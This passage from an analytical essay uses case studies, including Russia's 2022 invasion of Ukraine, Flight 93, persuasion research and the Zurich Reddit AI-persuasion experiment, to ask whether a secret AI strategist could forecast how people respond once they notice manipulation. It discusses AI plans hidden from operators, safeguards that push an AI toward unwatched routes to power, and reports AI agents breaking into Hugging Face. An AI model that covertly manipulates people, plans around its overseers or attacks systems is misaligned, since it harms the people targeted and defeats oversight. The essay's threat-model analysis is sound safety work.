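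Why the planners misread the data is less clear. Ukrainian officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB may have seen 48% as only a minority, and nobody knows whether the results reached the Kremlin accurately. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) relays an investigation that accuses the responsible FSB department of routinely misinterpreting information. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* summarizes a later RUSI study that found a habit of exaggerating successes to superiors. Nearly all this evidence passed through Ukraine's security services, which want to discredit the FSB, though Western officials confirmed key details for Miller and Belton.

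Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the FSB's misjudgment of Ukrainian society mattered much less than the planners' failure to ask what would happen if an assumption was wrong. The plan had no fallback and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change course. A very small group wrote it in secret, apparently without an independent team to challenge it, and fighting units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border. Two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, but the captured plans support their account on this point. Secrecy makes rehearsal worse for human strategists because it keeps out the people who would find the flaws. An AI that could act as its own critic could plan in secret without this disadvantage, provided it was willing to doubt its own assumptions.

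Some people did foresee the resistance. In RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*, Roger McDermott describes an article that Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired Russian colonel, published on February 3 in a military paper read by senior officers. Khodarenok wrote that anyone who thought Ukrainians wouldn't defend their government knew nothing about the country, and he predicted massive Western aid. RUSI's *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, published nine days before the invasion, also expected Ukrainians to fight.

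But it is easier to predict that people will resist than to predict whether they will succeed. American intelligence, which had no reason to flatter Vladimir Putin, also expected Russia to win quickly. The Intercept's *The CIA Thought Putin Would Quickly Conquer Ukraine* (2022) attributes part of that error to corruption, which had weakened the Russian army more than the CIA realized. Russia misjudged its own strength as well as Ukraine's will to resist.

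A better rehearsal might have predicted the direction of the change. RUSI's analysts got it right within a day by reasoning from history that air attacks and military casualties have often hardened a population against the attacker. Language models learn from text that includes this history, which supports the second view. But a planner couldn't have used it to predict the 24-point jump in confidence or that the president would stay in Kyiv.

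### Where speed worked anyway

Russia's plan depended on the argument from time, in this case that the war would end before other countries' responses could matter. In spring 2021 it had massed troops on the border, partly to see how Ukraine's foreign partners would react, and it concluded that they would respond too slowly. That may have been right for a ten-day war. But the forecast no longer held once the war went on longer, and from April 2022 Western countries were keeping Ukraine supplied.

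In the south the plan came much closer to success. On March 1 almost 80% of people there said they were ready to fight, yet Russian forces took the city of Kherson and held it for months. Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that speed gave Russia a realistic way to control territory even without popular support. According to the BBC, the FSB then kept control by copying government records to identify opponents, searching house by house and using torture to intimidate. At least 800 officials worked for it, some under coercion. The FSB reckoned it needed to control only 8% of a population to subdue an area.

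This is a serious exception to the first view. People in the south noticed the attack, hated it and wanted to resist, but most soon had few ways to do so. A strategist with enough force may be able to forecast people's behavior by limiting their options, without knowing much about what they want.

Russia also got a second attempt. After retreating from Kyiv, it concentrated on the eastern region of Donbas, where it made progress against Ukrainian troops who were running out of ammunition. A large state with nuclear weapons can survive a failed first attack and plan another, but an AI system might not get that chance if its operators discovered its plan.

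### United Flight 93

On September 11, 2001, passengers on one plane changed their behavior within half an hour. Earlier hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate, so passengers had been safest sitting still. The men who seized four American airliners that morning relied on this habit and encouraged it. One of them announced that his plane was returning to the airport and that the hijackers had demands.

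United Flight 93 took off more than 25 minutes late, and hijackers seized it at 9:28, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry. Passengers began calling their families at 9:37, according to the National Park Service's *September 11, 2001 Timeline*, and learned that two other planes had hit the World Trade Center. The Commission found that the passengers took a vote and attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and that the hijackers crashed the plane six minutes later in a field about 20 minutes' flight from Washington. Everyone on board died, but the hijackers didn't reach the Capitol or the White House.

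Nothing suggests that the passengers' preferences had changed; they wanted to live both when they sat still and when they attacked. As in the example of the forged emergency messages, their belief about where obedience would lead changed, and this took 20 minutes. At least one copy of the hijackers' written instructions included a warning to expect resistance, so they knew in general terms that it might come.

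The other three flights complicate the story.

| Flight | Time from hijacking to crash | What passengers knew of other hijackings | Revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 32 minutes | Nothing, as it was the first | None recorded |
| United 175 | 17–21 minutes | No sign that they knew | Some considered one |
| American 77 | 44–47 minutes | At least one passenger knew | None recorded |
| United 93 | 35 minutes | Several learned by phone | After 29 minutes |

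Passengers on United 175 considered storming the cockpit, apparently without knowing about the other planes, so news of the other attacks wasn't the only possible trigger for a revolt. On American 77, Barbara Olson learned of the two earlier crashes from her husband by phone, and the plane stayed in the air longer after its hijacking than United 93 did, but there is no record of a revolt. The difference may be how many people knew. The Commission names two callers from American 77, while at least twelve people on United 93 spoke to someone on the ground. One person who learns the truth can't overpower four hijackers, and a group can do so only if its members know that the others have learned it too.

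Organizations with far more information reacted more slowly. At 9:07 air traffic controllers in Boston asked the national command center to tell pilots to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the center did so. A United dispatcher began sending his own warnings at 9:19. His message reached Flight 93 at 9:24, and the puzzled captain was still asking for confirmation two minutes before the hijackers attacked. The order for every plane in the country to land came 39 minutes after the second crash in New York, at 9:42.

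Passengers continued to resist attackers after that day. That December, passengers and crew overpowered a man who was trying to light explosives in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. A plan that depended on passengers sitting still had worked on three of the four hijacked planes, but such a plan has been unlikely to succeed since.

### Attackers adjust too

Attackers also change their behavior in response to a defense. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), used quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to study what happened after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Strengthening embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of people outside them.

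An analyst with records only from before 1973 could have forecast the fall in hijackings fairly well and still have overestimated how many lives the detectors would save. This is Lucas's objection with the roles reversed, because the government was the strategist and the terrorists were the target. Enders and Sandler measured the change over many incidents, so their study is better evidence than any single attack. An economist could have predicted the direction of the change, because when one method becomes harder, people who still want the same result will look for an easier one.

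But for someone defending a society against an AI, the finding implies that a safeguard against one route to power may send the AI toward another that nobody is watching.

### Does a warning protect people from persuasion?

Manipulation is harder to notice than a hijacking, and psychologists have studied what happens when someone points it out. In a 1965 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears warned some teenagers that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Those who had ten minutes' notice resisted the talk more than those who had two minutes or none, apparently because they had used the time to think of counterarguments.

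Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined many such experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003). Warned people were generally harder to persuade once they heard the message. Before they heard it, however, they sometimes moved toward the speaker's position, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later, so a warning can temporarily help the manipulator.

Stronger preparation has a moderate effect. Researchers "inoculate" people by giving them a weak version of an argument together with a rebuttal. John Banas and Stephen Rains, in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), found that this raised resistance by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person is more resistant than about two-thirds of unprepared people. Outside experiments, however, targets rarely receive the rebuttal in advance.

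Telling people only that an AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

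This study comes close to the human half of the petition experiment, but its result probably doesn't apply to manipulation in general. If it did, it would count against the first view. The label told people who wrote the argument without suggesting a hidden purpose, and people can reasonably accept a good argument from a machine. They have a better reason to reject it if they learn that someone chose it to exploit them. Still, the result shows that b₁ can differ from b₀ with little change in behavior, so a strategist can fail to keep one fact secret and still get most of the effect.

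### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A real case of hidden AI persuasion became public in 2025. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counselor. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human comments, and that no user had raised the concern that AI might be writing the AI comments.

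The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. The moderators told members on April 26, 2025, and the reaction was quick and angry. Within days Reddit had banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers, who then gave up their plan to publish. In early May the company said it would do more to check that its users were human.

For four months, the manipulated users behaved much as a rehearsal on unsuspecting people would predict. After disclosure, they responded much as the first view predicts, but too late to undo the persuasion, and they directed most of their response at the university. The draft couldn't show whether anyone changed their mind back. An outcry in April would have mattered little to a strategist who only wanted to shift some opinions before a vote in February.

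The researchers were also easy to punish because they were identifiable and answered to an employer and an ethics committee. An anonymous operator who never confessed would not have faced these consequences.

### Institutional responses in 2026

In October 2026, word leaked early of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Within days, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Fearing an attack, they accepted an immediate loss of service to reduce the danger. By October 26 nobody had reported mass exploitation of the flaws, though it is impossible to say how much of that was due to the restrictions.

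The other response, a lawsuit, took about four months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it reaches the company that built the agents, which the website owners could not. An AI that rehearsed only its immediate target's reactions would miss the possibility of a lawsuit like this.

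A strategist would have found the website owners easier to predict than the governments. Limiting access is a standard precaution, and the people responsible could order it themselves. It was much less certain which government would sue, on what grounds and when.

### Surprise attacks and scams that keep working

Many targets never notice an attack, or notice the signs and explain them away, as Ukraine did in February 2022. In the FSB's survey, 90% of respondents knew about the Russian troops on the border, but Interfax reported that only 19% thought a full invasion highly likely, down from 28% a few days earlier. The CIA's director had given Zelensky a detailed warning in January, but Ukraine's spy chiefs followed it with a more doubtful briefing. Deception about where the attack would come left Russia with twelve times as many troops as Ukraine north of Kyiv.

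Egypt and Syria similarly surprised Israel in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had better weapons against Israel's air force. When Egyptian forces moved toward the front that spring, Israel called up reserves at some cost, but no attack came. Similar movements in October looked like another exercise, and Israel began full mobilization only on the morning of the attack. Leeper and Zha's "modest intervention" worked for an attacker here, because repeated movements had made an invasion force look normal. Israel recovered within about ten days and sent its own forces across the Suez Canal, so the surprise gave Egypt a strong start but protected it from Israel's response only briefly.

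People have failed to adapt to scams for even longer. Almost everyone has heard of fraudsters who pose as officials or relatives, yet Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The number of reports stayed about the same, but the share of those reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Each victim usually meets the fraudster alone and has to recognize the trick in the moment, so new people can keep falling for a scam that the public has known about for decades.

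Training people to recognize attacks helps less than one might hope. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Both groups knew that such emails existed, and their employer cared about the problem. A strategist who needs only a few people to make a mistake, rather than a whole population to obey, can rely on old behavior for a long time.

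People may also notice and still go along. RUSI's *Russia Through the Kremlin's Eyes* describes polling of Russians before and after the government began drafting men for the war in September 2022. Before the draft, they supported the war but showed little concern about it. Afterward, more people discussed the war and were pessimistic about it, but many of the pessimists supported measures to win it, and the government was in no danger. A forecaster who expected continued apathy would have missed the change in mood but correctly predicted that people would keep obeying.

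### The cases that leave no record

Known cases exaggerate how often noticing a manipulation defeats it. Suppose strategists try 100 manipulations, targets notice 20, and 15 of those 20 fail. The other 80 succeed unnoticed. A historian who studied every known case would find a failure rate of 75%, when the true rate is 15%. The Zurich experiment would probably have succeeded unnoticed if the researchers had kept quiet.

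The cases are also biased in the other direction, because governments stop some plots early and keep them secret, and a strategist who expects to fail may never try. Western agencies' warnings to Ukraine helped defeat an earlier Russian attempt to provoke a crisis inside the country, according to Ukrinform's *RUSI report highlights role of Russia's intelligence services in aggression against Ukraine*, and few people outside government knew of it at the time. Without a count of the hidden successes and failures, no one can estimate from these cases how likely a new strategy is to work.

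We can't tell from these cases what caused a particular outcome, because each happened once. Ukraine might have fallen if Zelensky had left Kyiv or if the Russian army had been as strong as its generals believed. Flight 93 might have reached Washington if it had taken off on time. We can be more certain of how quickly people responded. The passengers took 20 minutes after the first calls and the Ukrainian public took five days at most, but both could see their enemy. On Reddit, the target had nothing to react to until the announcement, about five months after the first comments.
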